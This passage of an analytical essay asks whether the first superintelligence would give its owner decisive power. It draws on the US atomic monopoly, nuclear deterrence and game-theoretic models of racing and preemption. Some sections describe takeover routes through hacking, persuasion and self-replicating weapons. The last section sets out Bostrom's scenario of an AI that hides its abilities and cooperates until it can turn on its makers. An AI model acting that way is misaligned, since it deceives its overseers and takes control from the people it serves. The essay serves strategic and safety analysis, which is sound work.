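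The bombs were also hard to deliver. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. Half of the practice runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

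The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while in March 1949 the Western allies could muster about ten to meet an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in about six months, or two by some estimates. They expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry slowly and then raise a large army, much as in the Second World War. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but might strengthen the people's will to fight.

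The United States therefore probably needed longer to convert its lead into control than the Soviet Union needed to catch up. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. It was better able to devastate the Soviet Union then, ten months after losing its nuclear monopoly, than at any time during the monopoly.

Moral and political restraint mattered too. Some officers and officials wanted a preventive war, but Gentile finds that it never became official policy, partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first. The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post in 1950 for publicly advocating preventive war. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Giving the monopoly away was also difficult. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* explains that news of Soviet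 spying made it harder for Truman to persuade Americans to accept international control.

The American nuclear monopoly may have given the United States some influence. Stalin dropped a request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and did not press his demands on Turkey. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but accepted defeat when the Western allies supplied the city by air. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the bomb, but concedes there is little direct evidence about Soviet thinking during the Berlin crisis.

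This is a good counterexample to the idea that the sole owner of a powerful technology will rule. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which, unlike an atomic bomb, could design a better bomber or plan a military campaign.

### Would an AI hold back?

Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might seize power where a government would not. States usually value what they already have more than what they might gain. Few would risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of making it ten times as large. That gamble breaks even on average, so an AI that valued every extra square kilometre equally would accept it at slightly better odds. People also follow moral rules and social roles that an AI may lack. They hesitate, too, because revolutions often turn out badly, while a superintelligence might predict the result more accurately.

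Human conspirators also have to worry about one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem. But a company would probably run its system as millions of copies, which might not all have the same goals.

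The last reason is that a nuclear war for world domination would have killed enormous numbers of people even if America had won. A country that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone would be much more tempted to seek domination.

Most of these reasons apply to an AI acting on its own behalf. If a government stays in charge of the AI, its voters, officials and generals can still object, as they could in the 1940s. Only the argument about cost, and perhaps the one about better predictions, would change a government's decision.

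### Better technology and enough of it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that developing the most advanced AI first may not bring domination. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They picture AI progress as numbered capability levels. A project at level 30 might have a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but perhaps no single step gives a decisive advantage over a rival just behind. The leader would then need a large lead, which may be hard to get if the frontier becomes harder to advance and followers can imitate or steal the leader's work.

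This objection is strongest when takeoffs overlap. If the leader finishes alone, its lead in capability over rivals is about as large as it could be.

Their point about quantities applies even if the leader finishes without a rival. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe about earlier general-purpose technologies, they suggest that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a superintelligence might have to wait for factories. If it designed an excellent drone and needed a million of them, factories making 20,000 a month would take 50 months. Even if output doubled every two months, production would take more than eight months, which is too long for a leader that is six months ahead.

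In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much technology can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, so the war is little evidence of how quickly a laboratory could equip an army.

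Winning battles doesn't guarantee control, either. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the political results it wanted. He counts all three wars as abject failures. That seems harsh for Iraq, where the invasion removed the government, though it took years of occupation to establish another.

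### Ways to avoid the factories

A superintelligence might not need to build an army. Bostrom's list of strategically useful skills includes hacking, persuasion and research into new technology, and each could reduce the need for manufacturing.

Hacking may be the fastest route to control because it uses machines that already exist. A system that could take over an enemy's networks might disable its forces without firing a shot. Mateusz doubts this would be easy against a superpower. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took several years to prepare, and much of the work was gathering intelligence about the target. He argues that gathering intelligence will be harder for AI to learn than writing the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars involving countries that are good at them. But this evidence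 comes from human hackers. Claude Mythos Preview has since found software flaws on its own, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at gathering intelligence too.

Persuasion also uses existing resources, namely other people. Bostrom imagines an advertising campaign so effective that whole populations agree to lay down their arms. Winning over a few officials might take days, but winning over a hostile country could take much longer, especially if its government controls the news.

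New self-replicating weapons could make the quantity objection irrelevant because, as Bostrom notes, the first stock could be microscopic. The leader would still have to develop them, and biological experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. C could therefore be anything from days to years, depending on which route works.

### The nuclear arsenals

The leader's rivals might already have nuclear weapons, an obstacle America did not face in 1945. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state overpower others while nuclear deterrence still works, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes deterrence altogether. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

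A strategic monopoly requires almost perfect reliability. If an enemy has 100 launchers and the leader has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the leader has a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 percent, each attack would need a 99.9 percent chance of success. The leader also couldn't rehearse the whole operation without revealing it.

Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles and improved defences to stop any that survive. The political scientist James Fearon replies, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that there could be countermeasures to these methods that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Two security specialists interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani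 on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) think that deterrence will probably survive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says that disarming a nuclear power is nearly impossible today, but that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Even if it does, the leader would need time to build the sensors and interceptors, and its rivals could use that time to hide their launchers or build more.

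### Reasons to race and reasons to attack

People who want their country to race often argue that a small lead could become decisive. Aschenbrenner argues this, though he sometimes speaks of a lead of a couple of years instead of months. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Some people who want to race don't expect a war. Amadori and colleagues describe a plan in which the United States gets far enough ahead that its rivals agree to give up the race in return for a share of the benefits and a US promise not to interfere in their affairs.

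Critics reply that rivals can follow the same reasoning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. A state that expected its enemy to get there first would then see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. They argue that the leader can avoid this danger only if the rival fails to understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it might win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the case for racing, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third requires a race so close that nobody can count on winning.

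A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with a nuclear standoff. There a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and π is the chance that it succeeds. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a one-in-ten chance. Secure arsenals keep the peace by making π small. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate, so fear of retaliation doesn't restrain anyone. But this assumes that the winner gains that dominance almost immediately. If it takes a year, the loser keeps its weapons during that year and can threaten to use them.

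Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how doubts about domination affect the decision to race. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| One country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

If the supporters' numbers are right, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the revised numbers are right, racing helps only if the rival races too. Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so publicly committing to race could lead a rival to race when it might otherwise have held back.

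*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making the threat of attack explicit. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They would start with covert methods and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let projects do without large data centres. If projects also became resistant to hacking, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, and a government might target the wrong building.

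A fast takeoff makes this kind of deterrence more dangerous. With a one-month takeoff and a two-month conversion, other states have three months to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. A government that doubts it could act so quickly has a reason to attack before the takeoff starts, when the evidence is weakest. It might do so because it mistakenly believes superintelligence would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

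### The leader's control over its own system

A project that finishes alone may also fail to control what it has built. Bostrom stresses that the system would hold the power first and might use it against its makers as well as everyone else. He describes how it could cooperate and hide its abilities until nobody could stop it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that made it. They think superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest. Even if the system obeys, it may obey only the few people who run the project, and they could use it against their own government.

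Checking the system uses up part of the lead. In the earlier example, with a six-month lag and a two-month conversion, the leader could spend up to four months on safety tests and still gain control before the follower finished its takeoff. Aschenbrenner says it may be necessary to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, which in that example would leave no time for conversion. With a lag of 54 days, a two-month conversion would be too slow even without tests.
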